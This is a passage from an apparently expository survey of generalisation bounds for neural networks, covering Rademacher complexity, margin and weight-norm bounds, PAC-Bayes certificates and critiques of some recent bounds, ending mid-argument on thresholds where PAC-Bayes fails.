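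## Rademacher complexity, margins and weight norms

Rademacher complexity measures how well a function class can fit random labels on the training inputs. Like the VC dimension, it gives a uniform-convergence bound, but it averages over random labellings of one sample instead of taking the worst case over all samples. The bound is still vacuous for a large network with unrestricted weights, but it becomes useful if the weights are small relative to the margins on the training examples. This works well for linear models, but the relevant norms in deep networks are usually far too large.

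### Fitting coin flips

It is convenient here to write the two labels as +1 and −1. Fix the training inputs x₁, ..., xₙ, toss a fair coin for each to get a random sign σᵢ, and look for the function in the class H that matches the signs best. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average quality of this best match:

Rad(H) = average over σ of the largest (1/n)(σ₁h(x₁) + ... + σₙh(xₙ)) over all h in H

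For a classifier, the quantity being maximised is 1 minus twice its error rate on the random labels. If the best classifier in H gets 30% of them wrong on average, Rad(H) is 0.4. A class with only one classifier has a complexity of 0, and a class that fits every labelling of the sample has the maximum, 1.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H has a generalisation gap of at most

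Rad(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Like the proof of the VC bound, this proof starts with a ghost sample, a second independent sample of the same size. On average, the largest gap in the class is no more than the largest difference between a classifier's error rates on the two samples. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples changes no probabilities, so a coin toss can decide each swap, and these tosses become the random signs. The VC proof then counts labellings, whereas this one keeps the average over the signs. The second term of the bound covers chance deviations of the largest gap and of Rad(H) from their means.

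Rad(H) depends only on the training inputs, so a learner can estimate it by training on random labels and measuring how well its predictions match them. Changing one label changes the best match by at most 2/n, so one run is nearly enough. For 10,000 examples, the average over all random labelings exceeds the result of a single run by at most 0.025 with 95% confidence. Finding the VC dimension would require a search through all possible sets of inputs. However, the estimate of Rad(H) is too low to support a guarantee if training misses the best match in the class.

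The VC dimension d gives a bound on Rademacher complexity. If H produces N different labellings of the sample, Massart's lemma limits Rad(H) to √(2 · ln N/n), and the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits N to (en/d)^d. For half-spaces in 10 dimensions and 10,000 examples, this gives a complexity of at most 0.13 and a gap of at most 0.17, compared with 0.28 from the VC bound. N can also be much smaller than the Sauer–Shelah limit, because it counts labellings of the actual sample. Chaining, which approximates the class at finer and finer scales, removes the logarithm and leaves a gap of order √(d/n), as Alon, Hanneke and colleagues recount in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026).

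None of these refinements helps for large networks. A network that can fit any labelling of its training images has Rad(H) = 1, so the bound on the gap exceeds 100%, and the random-label experiments suggest that many ordinary networks can do this. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky point out in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) that an analysis based only on the number of labellings cannot distinguish the class of functions such a network can compute from the set of all functions. A better bound requires a smaller class, most commonly obtained by limiting the size of the weights.

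### Small weights in a linear model

Let F be the class of linear scores w · x, where the weight vector w has length at most B and every input has length at most R. The match with the random signs is

(1/n) · w · (σ₁x₁ + ... + σₙxₙ)

The best w has length B and points in the same direction as the sum in brackets, so the largest match is B/n times the length of that sum. The sum is a random walk of n steps, each at most R long and taken forwards or backwards at random. Its squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of the inputs, plus cross terms σᵢσⱼ(xᵢ · xⱼ), which average to zero. The average squared length is therefore at most nR², and the average length is at most R√n. Hence

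Rad(F) ≤ BR/√n

The number of weights does not appear in this bound. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017) take it as their model of what a bound for neural networks should look like.

Limiting B restricts the scores but not the labels, so the bound must take account of how decisive the scores are. The margin of a training example is its score multiplied by its label, which is positive if the prediction is right. Choose a threshold γ, and define a loss that is 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a margin of at least γ, and falls in a straight line in between. This "ramp loss" is never lower than the ordinary error, and it changes at most 1/γ times as fast as the score. A standard result, the contraction lemma, then limits its Rademacher complexity to 1/γ times that of the scores. With probability at least 1 − δ,

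true error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2BR/(γ√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

Suppose 10,000 images, scaled to length 1, all lie on the correct side of a flat boundary through the origin and at least 0.2 away from it. Then B = R = 1 and γ = 0.2, and the true error is at most 0.10 + 0.04, or 14%. This limit is the same whether each image has 784 pixels or 784 million. For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, the VC bound on the gap is about 163 percentage points, even with the tighter count of labellings. Strictly, one must fix B and γ before seeing the data, but a union bound over a list of candidate values loosens the result only slightly.

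The same formula gives a proper guarantee for the classifier of Lee and Cherkassky, which had 2,000 features, 800 training images and a weight vector of length 1.8. If the classifier fits every label exactly, all the margins are 1. With B = 2, its true error is then at most 29% if the inputs have length 1 or less. If the inputs have the maximum length that the feature scaling allows, about 45, the bound rises to over 600%.

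### The fat-shattering dimension

The fat-shattering dimension uses margins to extend the VC dimension to functions with real-valued outputs. A class fat-shatters n points at scale γ if there are fixed thresholds r₁, ..., rₙ, one per point, such that, for each of the 2^n ways to mark the points "high" or "low", some function in the class is at least rᵢ + γ/2 at every high point and at most rᵢ − γ/2 at every low one. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set of points that the class fat-shatters at that scale. For functions that output only 0 or 1, the fat-shattering dimension at γ = 1 equals the VC dimension.

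The random walk also limits this dimension for linear scores. If they fat-shatter n points, then for every pattern of signs some w puts each score at least γ/2 on the correct side of its threshold. Adding up these n inequalities gives

nγ/2 ≤ w · (σ₁x₁ + ... + σₙxₙ) − (σ₁r₁ + ... + σₙrₙ)

The thresholds cancel when we average over all patterns, and the first term is at most BR√n, so n is at most (2BR/γ)². Half-spaces whose boundaries must stay at least 0.2 away from every point can therefore shatter at most 25 points at distance 1 from the origin, in any number of dimensions. Without the margin, half-spaces on 784-pixel images can shatter 785 points.

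In October 2026, Alon and colleagues settled how many examples such a class needs. If d is now the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, and the functions take values between −1 and 1, then order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to bring every function's average on the sample within γ + ε of its true average. They also proved that some classes need this many. Earlier results either needed extra logarithmic factors or only bounded the gap by a constant multiple of γ, plus ε. The γ is unavoidable in general, because a class may contain functions that are almost γ lower on the training inputs than everywhere else, and differences that small do not raise the dimension at scale γ. The theorem leaves its constant unspecified, so it gives no numerical value for a trained network.

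Peter Bartlett's 1998 paper, which built on his 1996 conference paper, used the fat-shattering dimension to study neural networks. He concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "the size of the weights is more important than the size of the network". He measured the size of the weights by adding up the absolute values of those entering each unit.

The Rademacher complexity of a two-layer network can be bounded regardless of how many hidden units it has. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. If the absolute values of the output weights add up to at most A, the output is at most A times a weighted average of hidden units, some with their signs reversed. An average cannot match random signs better than its best member does, so the network's complexity is at most A times that of a single hidden unit taken with either sign. Such a bound can remain useful when a network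 has more weights than training examples. Sellke notes in *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) that it also fits the common practice of weight decay and early stopping.

### The spectral-norm bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky extended the margin approach to networks with many layers and many output categories. For ReLU networks, leaving out constants and some logarithms, their bound is

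true error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + R · S · ln(h)/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

where S, the spectral complexity, is

S = (s₁ · s₂ · ... · s_L) · ((b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + ... + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3))^(3/2)

The symbols have these meanings:

- The margin is the score of the correct category minus the highest score of any other category.
- R is again the largest input length. The original theorem uses the root mean square length of the training inputs, which can be smaller.
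- sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch any vector. Since ReLU units never increase distances, the product of the sᵢ limits how far the output can move when the input moves by 1.
- bᵢ adds up the lengths of the weight vectors of all the units in layer i, measured from a reference matrix chosen in advance. The reference can be zero or, for networks whose layers are close to copying their input, the identity matrix.
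- h is the largest number of units in any layer, or the number of input coordinates if that is larger.

The width h appears only inside a logarithm, but bᵢ can also grow with h. For example, a layer that copies 1,000 numbers unchanged has sᵢ = 1, and its bᵢ is 1,000 when measured from the zero matrix but 0 when measured from the identity matrix.

The proof replaces each layer's matrix with the nearest one from a finite list. A small error in one layer can be multiplied by the spectral norm of every later layer, so the lists must be fine enough to offset this growth, which is why the bound contains the product of the spectral norms. Multiplying the lengths of the lists gives the number of networks needed to approximate the whole class, and chaining converts this number into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

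Dividing by the margin and multiplying by the norms keeps the bound unchanged when the weights are rescaled. With zero as the reference, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves both S and the margins unchanged. Doubling only the last layer doubles both, so their ratio stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows why this normalisation is essential by considering a bound with the margin but without the norms, which anyone could lower at will by scaling up the weights.

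Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky tested the bound on an AlexNet trained without weight decay or other regularisers. They plotted the margins of all the training examples, each divided by the spectral complexity and the size of the inputs, but did not report the bound's value. For CIFAR-10, the raw margins looked similar with true and random labels, but the normalised margins were clearly smaller with random labels. Normalised margins were much larger on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which divides similar photographs into 100 categories, they were about as small as on CIFAR-10 with random labels. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but the normalised margins stabilised. Unlike the VC bound, this bound varies with the labels and the difficulty of the task.

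### Removing the dependence on depth

Other bounds use the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights. Let P be the product of the Frobenius norms of all L layers. An earlier proof removed the layers one at a time, and applying the contraction lemma at each layer multiplied the bound by 2. The resulting bound is of order 2^L · RP/√n, so for ten layers it contains a factor of 1,024 even if every norm is 1.

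Golowich and colleagues reduced 2^L to √L with a change in the order of steps. Let X be n times the best match with the random signs. For any positive number λ, the average of X is at most

(1/λ) · ln(average of e^(λX))

They peeled off the layers inside the exponential. The factors of 2 still multiply to 2^L, but they now sit inside a logarithm, so they contribute only L · ln 2/λ. A larger λ shrinks this term and increases the contribution of the random signs, which grows in proportion to λ. Balancing the two gives

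Rad(F) ≤ RP · (√(2 · ln 2 · L) + 1)/√n

For ten layers the factor is now 4.7.

They also found a bound with no explicit dependence on depth or width. A weight matrix's Frobenius norm is at least as large as its spectral norm. If the product of the Frobenius norms across layers is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms, then in a very deep network some layer must have nearly equal norms. That layer passes on little more than a single number, so the layers after it act like a function of one variable, however many there are. However, this bound falls only like 1/n^(1/4) instead of 1/√n.

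Sellke kept the faster rate and replaced √L with a quantity that usually stops growing with depth. If each spectral norm is at most half the Frobenius norm, his factor is at most 15√2, or about 21, at any depth. Because of the constant 15, this limit is lower than the factor of Golowich and colleagues only for networks with about 300 layers or more.

### Why the products are so large

All of these bounds still contain a product of the layers' norms. Golowich and colleagues point out that if each layer's Frobenius norm is at least 2, this product is again at least 2^L.

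Typical norms are larger than that. Consider a network with ten layers of 100 ReLU units, whose random initial weights have variance 2/100 (standard Kaiming initialisation). Each layer leaves the mean squared length of a signal unchanged, but its spectral norm is about 2.8 and its Frobenius norm about 14, so the products over ten layers are about 33,000 and 3 × 10¹¹. Since the bounds shrink like 1/√n, offsetting a factor of 33,000 takes about a billion times as many examples.

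The spectral product is how much a network would stretch a signal if the signal entered every layer in the direction that layer stretches most, and no ReLU unit set any of it to zero. Ordinary signals do not line up like this, but in some networks with the same norms they do. Both Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and Golowich and colleagues proved lower bounds on the Rademacher complexity that contain the product, so a sharper proof cannot remove it from a bound that covers all networks with given norms. Golowich and colleagues also showed that limits on the spectral norms alone cannot make a bound independent of width.

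*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) computed the spectral-norm bound for networks with nine hidden layers trained on all 60,000 MNIST training images. The first two hidden layers had 2,048 units each, and the other seven had between 64 and 4,096. The values ranged from 2.1 × 10¹⁵ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶, while the actual generalization gaps were about 0.02. Li and Xu compare these values with VC dimensions. Even if one treats the smallest value as a dimension, dividing it by n and taking the square root, the resulting bound is about 190,000.

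Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, call VC, norm-based and spectral bounds vacuous at practical scale. Other researchers have found that norm-based bounds can even increase with the size of the training set.

### Measuring from the initial weights

In a wide network, training often moves the weights only a short distance from their random starting point. Because the starting point does not depend on the training labels, a bound can treat it as a fixed reference and penalize only the distance the weights move from it.

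*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (Lei and Xie, April 2026) applies this idea to networks with one hidden layer. Let wⱼ be the weights entering hidden unit j, wⱼ⁰ their initial values, and vⱼ the weight from that unit to the output. The paper replaces the standard path-norm, which is the sum of |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ‖ over the hidden units, with the sum of |vⱼ| · ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖.

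The new path-norm can be much smaller than the standard one. Suppose that each initial wⱼ has length 1 and each vⱼ has size 1/√m, a common choice in theoretical work. With m = 262,144, the standard path-norm is 512 before training begins, while the new one is 0. For 13,007 inputs of length 1, the standard path-norm already gives a bound of about 18 on the gap. In the new bound, a separate term accounts for the output weights acting on the initial hidden units. This part is a linear model, so width causes no difficulty there.

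Earlier bounds could also measure distance from the initial weights, but they had other limitations. The spectral-norm bound adds up how far each unit's weights move, and this sum can be √m times the Frobenius norm of the total movement. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proved a size-independent bound for one hidden layer, but only for smooth activations, which exclude the ReLU.

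Lei and Xie's main difficulty was that the usual path-norm proof rescales each ReLU unit's weight vector to length 1, which fails when distances are measured from wⱼ⁰. They instead grouped the units by how far their weights had moved, using ranges that double in size, and bounded the complexity of each group separately. The resulting bound depends only logarithmically on the number of units. They also proved a lower bound for the class defined by Frobenius norms that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

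They computed the full bound, with all its constants, for ReLU networks trained to tell 1s from 7s on MNIST and aeroplanes from cars on CIFAR-10. The MNIST networks had between 64 and 262,144 hidden units, and the largest had more than 260 million weights for 13,007 training images. Of the bounds they compared, theirs was the only one that stayed below 1 in every setting. The older ones included the spectral-norm bound and that of Golowich and colleagues. A bound on the gap below 1 is non-vacuous by the usual definition, but the limit on the true error is this bound plus the training loss, and guessing already achieves 50% error on two equally common categories. The result also covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it avoids the product over many layers that makes the deep bounds large.

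### A separate bound for each trained network

In May 2026, Li and Xu proposed a bound that assigns each trained network its own complexity, rather than one shared by all networks whose norms are below some limit. The bound uses a probability distribution over networks, chosen before seeing the data. The pointwise dimension of a trained network at scale ε is ln(1/p), where p is the probability of drawing a network whose losses are within ε of its own on average. If p is one in a million, the dimension is 13.8. Up to constants and a confidence term, the generalization gap with n training examples is at most ε + √(dimension/n), with ε chosen to minimize the sum.

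Li and Xu applied this to deep networks by deriving the Riemannian Dimension, an upper limit on the pointwise dimension. It depends on the effective rank of the signals entering each layer, the number of directions in which they vary appreciably across the data. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. If its incoming signals have an effective rank of 12, as in one layer of their widest MNIST network, it contributes about (4,096 + 4,096) · 12, or 98,000, times a logarithmic factor. Products of norms also enter only through logarithms.

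The table shows three of the MNIST networks. The last column is calculated from the reported dimensions with all constants set to 1.

| Units in each of the last seven hidden layers | Weights | Real gap | Spectral-norm bound | Riemannian Dimension | √(dimension/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 million | 0.021 | 3.1 × 10¹⁵ | 64 million | 33 |
| 512 | 8.4 million | 0.019 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 53 million | 30 |
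| 4,096 | 115 million | 0.021 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 48 million | 28 |

The Riemannian Dimension falls as the networks get wider, even though the number of weights rises almost twentyfold. For ResNets on CIFAR-10, it falls from 8.8 million with 20 layers to 2.6 million with 110, and the measured generalization gap also falls, from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points. The VC dimension rises with network size, so the Riemannian Dimension is closer to what happens in practice.

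However, these values give vacuous guarantees. Li and Xu report the dimension, not the resulting bound, but √(dimension/n) is at least 28 for the MNIST networks and between 7 and 14 for the ResNets. For all the ResNets, the dimension is larger than the number of weights. Part of the excess may come from calculating the dimension with products of spectral norms, since measuring each network's sensitivity directly would give smaller numbers.

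The computed values also rest on an unproved assumption. The unconditional theorem depends on the signals the network would produce over the whole data distribution, which nobody can observe. To calculate the dimension from the training sample, Li and Xu assume that signals from new inputs lie almost entirely in the directions that the training inputs already occupy. They leave open which properties of the learned signals would guarantee this.

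## PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a learner that outputs a probability distribution over hypotheses instead of a single one. The bound on the generalisation gap depends on how far this distribution is from one chosen before seeing the data. In 2017 the approach guaranteed error rates well below 100% for networks with many more weights than training examples, but only with random noise in the weights. Attempts to prove guarantees for the ordinary trained network have either relied on held-out data or contained errors.

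### The theorem and its proof

Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a prior distribution P over hypotheses. After seeing the data, it chooses a posterior distribution Q over the same hypotheses. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q need not follow from P by Bayes' rule, and P need not represent a correct belief. To classify an input, the learner draws a hypothesis at random from Q and uses the label it predicts. The training error and true error of Q are the average training error and average true error of hypotheses drawn from Q.

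The KL divergence from P to Q is

KL(Q‖P) = average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over hypotheses h drawn from Q

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if Q gives positive probability to something that P rules out. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s, in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), and related papers. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the form now in common use, which includes an improvement by Andreas Maurer. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

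true error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n))

The proof rests on a change of measure, which replaces an average over Q, which depends on the data, with an average over P, which does not. For any function f of the hypothesis,

average of f over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(average of e^f over P)

The derivation rewrites the average of e^f over P as an average of e^f · P/Q over Q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, which here is the average of f over Q minus the KL divergence. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (Vashishtha, 2026) attributes the formula to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan and describes it as an ancestor of both PAC-Bayes and information-theoretic bounds.

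Now let f(h) be n · kl(training error of h ‖ true error of h), where

kl(q‖p) = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

measures how far an observed error rate q is from a true rate p. For any fixed h, the average of e^f over all possible samples is at most 2√n. Because P does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds after averaging over P. By Markov's inequality, the average of e^f over P then exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. If it does not exceed this value, the change of measure gives

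kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n

This last step also uses the convexity of kl, which ensures that the kl between the average error rates is at most the average of the kl values. The square-root form follows because kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)². The kl form is tighter, especially when the training error is small.

### What the KL term charges for

The proof only has to bound the probability that one average over P is unusually large, so it doesn't have to count hypotheses or labellings. That average does not depend on Q, so the learner can choose Q in any way after seeing the data, and the only penalty for the choice is Q's distance from P.

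For a finite class with a uniform prior, putting all of Q on one hypothesis gives a KL divergence of ln|H|, which recovers the finite-class bound apart from a small logarithmic term. Other choices of Q can give a much smaller divergence. Suppose that one in a thousand networks drawn from the prior fits the training data well, and Q is the prior restricted to those networks. The KL divergence is then ln 1,000, or about 7 nats, whatever the VC dimension of the class.

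With real-valued weights and a continuous prior, any exact setting of the weights has prior probability zero, so putting all of Q on one trained network makes the KL divergence between Q and the prior infinite. Q has to be spread over a region of weights, which is why the guarantee is for a randomised predictor. The bound also gives a guarantee for a majority vote over Q, although this too is a different predictor from the trained network. Whenever the vote is wrong, networks holding at least half of Q's probability are wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the average error under Q.

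The usual choice for both distributions is a Gaussian. Let P be centred on weights w₀ with standard deviation σ₀ for every weight, and let Q be centred on the trained weights w with standard deviation σ. For W weights,

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ₀²) + (W/2) · (σ²/σ₀² − 1 + ln(σ₀²/σ²))

The first term grows with the distance between the trained weights and w₀. If w₀ is the random starting point and training moves the weights a total distance of 100σ₀ from it, this term is 5,000 nats. The second term is zero when σ = σ₀ and rises as the posterior narrows.

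For a network with 472,000 weights, giving the posterior noise a standard deviation 10% smaller than the prior's adds about 4,900 nats to the KL divergence, and halving the standard deviation adds about 150,000. With 55,000 training examples, these amounts alone contribute 21 and 117 percentage points to the square-root bound.

A low bound therefore requires weights that tolerate a lot of noise. If the trained network lies in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights hardly change the error, σ can be large while the training error of Q stays low. In a sharp minimum, a narrow posterior gives a high KL term and a wide one gives a high training error. The noise can also differ between weights, so a weight that hardly affects the error can keep the prior's distribution and add nothing to the KL term.

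Flatness alone is not a reliable measure, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its sensitivity to noise without changing the function it computes. The PAC-Bayes bound remains valid after rescaling, although its value changes.

A careless choice of Gaussians can give a useless bound. As a baseline on MNIST, Vashishtha centred the prior on zero with σ₀ = 1 and used the largest posterior noise that reduced accuracy by at most 3%. For a linear classifier with 7,850 weights, this noise was σ = 0.07 and the bound was 45%. For a convolutional network with 4.2 million weights, it was σ = 0.048, which adds about 2.5 nats per weight to the KL divergence, and the bound was 947%.

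### A non-vacuous bound for a large network

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy showed in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) that carefully chosen Gaussians could give far tighter bounds. They searched for the posterior that minimizes the bound, building on the work of John Langford and Rich Caruana, who had tried this on small networks in 2001.

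Dziugaite and Roy (2017) used 55,000 MNIST images and grouped the ten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They first trained a ReLU network with stochastic gradient descent. They then centred a Gaussian posterior on the trained weights, gave each weight its own noise level, and adjusted both the centres and the noise levels by gradient descent on the PAC-Bayes bound. Because the error rate changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, they replaced it with a smooth loss during this second stage, then calculated the final bound with the real error rate.

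They centred the prior on the random initial weights instead of zero, so the distance term measured only how far the weights moved from where they started. They chose σ₀ from a list fixed in advance and used a union bound to account for the choice.

| Units in hidden layers | Labels | Weights | Test error, trained network | Test error, randomised network | KL (nats) | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
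| 600 | True | 472,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1,200 and 1,200 | True | 2.4 million | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 600 | Random | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | over 100% |

The smallest network's VC dimension had an upper bound of 26 million, which gives a gap between training and test error of about 2,200 percentage points even with the constants in √(d/n) set to 1. The certified error of 16.1% is nearly five times the randomised network's actual error, but far below the 50% expected from guessing. The 16.1% figure depends on using the kl form of the theorem, since the square-root form gives about 24% for the same posterior.

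Unlike the VC bound, the PAC-Bayes bound depends on whether the labels are real or random. When the same network was fitted to random labels, the KL divergence between the posterior and the prior was about 40 times as large, and the bound rose above 100%. The true error was 50%, so a valid bound had to be at least that high.

The bound applies only to the randomised network, which made almost twice as many mistakes as the trained one. It still rose with network size, from 16.1% to 22.3%, although the larger trained network had the lower test error.

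### Priors learned from part of the data

The theorem requires the prior to be independent of the examples used to calculate the bound, but the prior may depend on other examples. A learner can therefore bring the prior close to the posterior by training a network on part of the data and centring the prior on that network, then use the rest of the data to calculate the bound.

María Pérez-Ortiz, Omar Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, combined such priors with training objectives taken directly from PAC-Bayes bounds. According to *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the resulting certificate for a fully connected MNIST network was about 2.3%, with a test error of about 1.4%. The network classified all ten digits, a harder task than the one Dziugaite and Roy had used.

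Bazinet and colleagues ran the same method on newer networks. They trained the prior on 20% of the training data for MNIST and on 60% or 70% for CIFAR-10. The certificates hold with 99% confidence.

| Dataset | KL (nats) | Test error, randomised network | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.7 | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.6 | 11.3% | 14.0% |

A KL divergence of 1.6 nats for a network with millions of weights means that the posterior is very close to the prior. Nearly all the learning took place on the first part of the data, for which the theorem gives no guarantee, and the second part was used for little more than checking the result.

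An ordinary held-out test can also certify a network's error, and it takes less computation. It is the special case of PAC-Bayes in which the prior and posterior are the same single network, so the KL term is zero. For CIFAR-10, training the prior on 70% of the data left about 10,800 images. If a fixed network misclassified 11.3% of them, the exact binomial test would bound its true error at about 12%, lower than the 14.0% from PAC-Bayes. For MNIST, the corresponding bounds are about 1% from the held-out test and 2.3% from PAC-Bayes. Most of the gap on MNIST probably comes from estimating the average error of the posterior Q from a limited number of random draws, because a KL of 4.7 with the remaining 34,560 images would give a bound of only about 1.1%.

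Learned priors still have a practical advantage when examples are scarce, because the second part of the data can contribute to training as well as to the certificate. But they weaken PAC-Bayes as an explanation of generalisation. With Dziugaite and Roy's prior, the bound shows that a large region of good networks lies near a random starting point, whereas a prior trained on most of the data gives a bound showing that a network which already generalises does well on further examples.

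### Certifying the trained network itself

Engineers normally deploy one fixed network without noise in its weights. Bazinet and colleagues certify such a network through a surrogate, a second predictor that already has a good bound. The network can be wrong where the surrogate is right only if the two disagree, so

true error of the network ≤ true error of the surrogate + probability that they disagree

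Measuring disagreement requires new inputs but no labels. Any kind of surrogate will do, and the network's architecture and training method do not matter.

Their CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18, had a test error of 5.8%. With the PAC-Bayes network in the table as its surrogate, the certificate was 28.1%, about half from the surrogate's own bound and half from disagreement between the two networks. The best CIFAR-10 certificate was 17.4%. For MNIST, the best certificate was 1.8%, with a test error of 0.5%.

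These certificates are valid, but the best ones came from the simplest surrogate, a network of the same type trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest. This amounts to a held-out test followed by a disagreement check. For CIFAR-10, the disagreement check used about 9,000 images set aside from the training data. If Bazinet and colleagues had used the labels of those images, testing the ResNet-18 directly would have given a limit of about 6.5%.

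The method makes more sense when unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive. It can also compare two models when neither has a useful bound of its own. Bazinet and colleagues trained the language models DistilBERT and GPT-2 to classify product reviews, then compressed them to 4 bits per weight. For the best compressed versions, the bound on the difference in error rate from the originals was about 2 percentage points.

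In October 2026, Göring and colleagues proposed a certificate that does not use the weights at all. They take the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as coordinates, and classify each new input by a majority vote among its nearest neighbours in the training set. To get a bound for the network itself, they split the training data into five parts and retrain the network five times, leaving out one part each time. The certificate adds upper limits on three rates:

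- how often the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on the part left out,
- how often the rule disagrees with the retrained network on that part,
- how often the retrained network disagrees with the original one on new, unlabelled inputs.

For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the three observed rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. After allowing for sampling error, the certificate was 12.4%, and the test error was 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the certificate was 44.6%, and the test error was 19.4%.

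This proof is also sound, but again a direct test is better. The held-out images have labels, so one can count the retrained network's mistakes on them. The resulting error rate cannot exceed the sum of the first two rates, and it needs only one allowance for sampling error instead of two. The unlabelled inputs were the standard CIFAR-10 test images, and testing the original network on them with their labels would certify an error of about 4.7%.

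The separate terms are more informative than their total. When Göring and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 step by step, the nearest-neighbour error fell steadily, and the double-descent peak appeared only in the disagreement between the nearest-neighbour rule and the network. This suggests that near the interpolation threshold the hidden layers already separate the classes well, but the final layer makes poor use of that separation.

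They also found a possible reason why bounds based on noisy weights are loose. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a ResNet-18's weights reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the nearest-neighbour rule applied to the same noisy network still reached 84%. The final layer seems to be the most sensitive to noise, so a Gaussian posterior has to be narrow to protect it.

### Certificates that ignore the labels

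Two other, more ambitious proposals are meant to bound the true error of large networks from the training data alone. Both add a fixed amount to the training error, regardless of the labels. The random-label experiments show that such a bound can hold only if this amount is large enough to make the bound vacuous.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) divide the space of inputs into 200 cells and count how many training examples fall into each. Their bound assumes only independent examples and a bounded loss. They report error bounds below 100% for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks with up to 645 million weights. One vision transformer had a training error of 3.5%, a test error of 20.3% and an error bound of 30.0%.

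They add 36.7, 32.0 or 26.5 percentage points to the training error, depending on how they draw the cells, and the amount is the same for every network. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%. With the same images and cells, adding the largest amount gives a certificate of 41.5%, but the true error on random labels in 1,000 categories is 99.9%.

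The theorem is therefore false as stated. The proof mistakenly treats the trained network as fixed while averaging over possible training samples. For a network chosen independently of the sample, the average training loss in each cell equals the true loss there. Training breaks this equality because it selects the network for its low loss on the sample. Bazinet and colleagues used the bound as a baseline and obtained 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, close to the error rate of guessing.

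In October 2026, Vashishtha proposed keeping the PAC-Bayes theorem but placing the prior on data sources instead of weights. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over probability distributions. Drawing a source from it and training on that source produces a random network. Applying the same procedure to two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them (the data-processing inequality). The divergence between the resulting distributions over weights is therefore at most the divergence between the distributions over sources, which does not depend on the number of weights.

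This inequality is correct, but the calculation that follows uses it in the wrong direction. To get a number, Vashishtha divides the inputs into 256 cells and compares only the probabilities that the sources assign to the cells. Merging inputs into cells can also only lower the KL divergence, so the result is a lower bound on the divergence between sources, while the theorem needs an upper bound. With the paper's uniform prior over continuous inputs, the full divergence is infinite, because a source drawn from the posterior gives positive probability to each exact training image and a source drawn from the prior almost never does.

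The reported certificates for six MNIST networks range from 8.8% to 16.1%. Each is the training error plus 8.7 points, whether the network is a linear classifier or has 4.2 million weights. The calculation would also add 8.7 points for a network that fitted random labels on the same images, although that network's true error would be 90%. The added amount looks independent of network size because the calculation uses no information about the network except its training error.

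### A simple class on which PAC-Bayes fails

PAC-Bayes can give useful bounds where the VC bound is vacuous, but Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) that it is not the more general theory. Their example is the class of thresholds on a line, which has VC dimension 1. Each rule in the class labels every point from some cut onwards 1 and every earlier point 0.

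In a simple version of the argument, the possible inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to k, and the learner has fixed a prior over thresholds. A threshold can fall in any of the k − 1 gaps between neighbouring numbers, so at least one gap has prior probability at most 1/(k − 1). Let t and t + 1 be the numbers on either side of that gap, and suppose the source produces each half the time, with label 0 for t and label 1 for t + 1. A threshold in that gap makes no mistakes, while any other threshold gives both numbers the same label and is wrong half the time.

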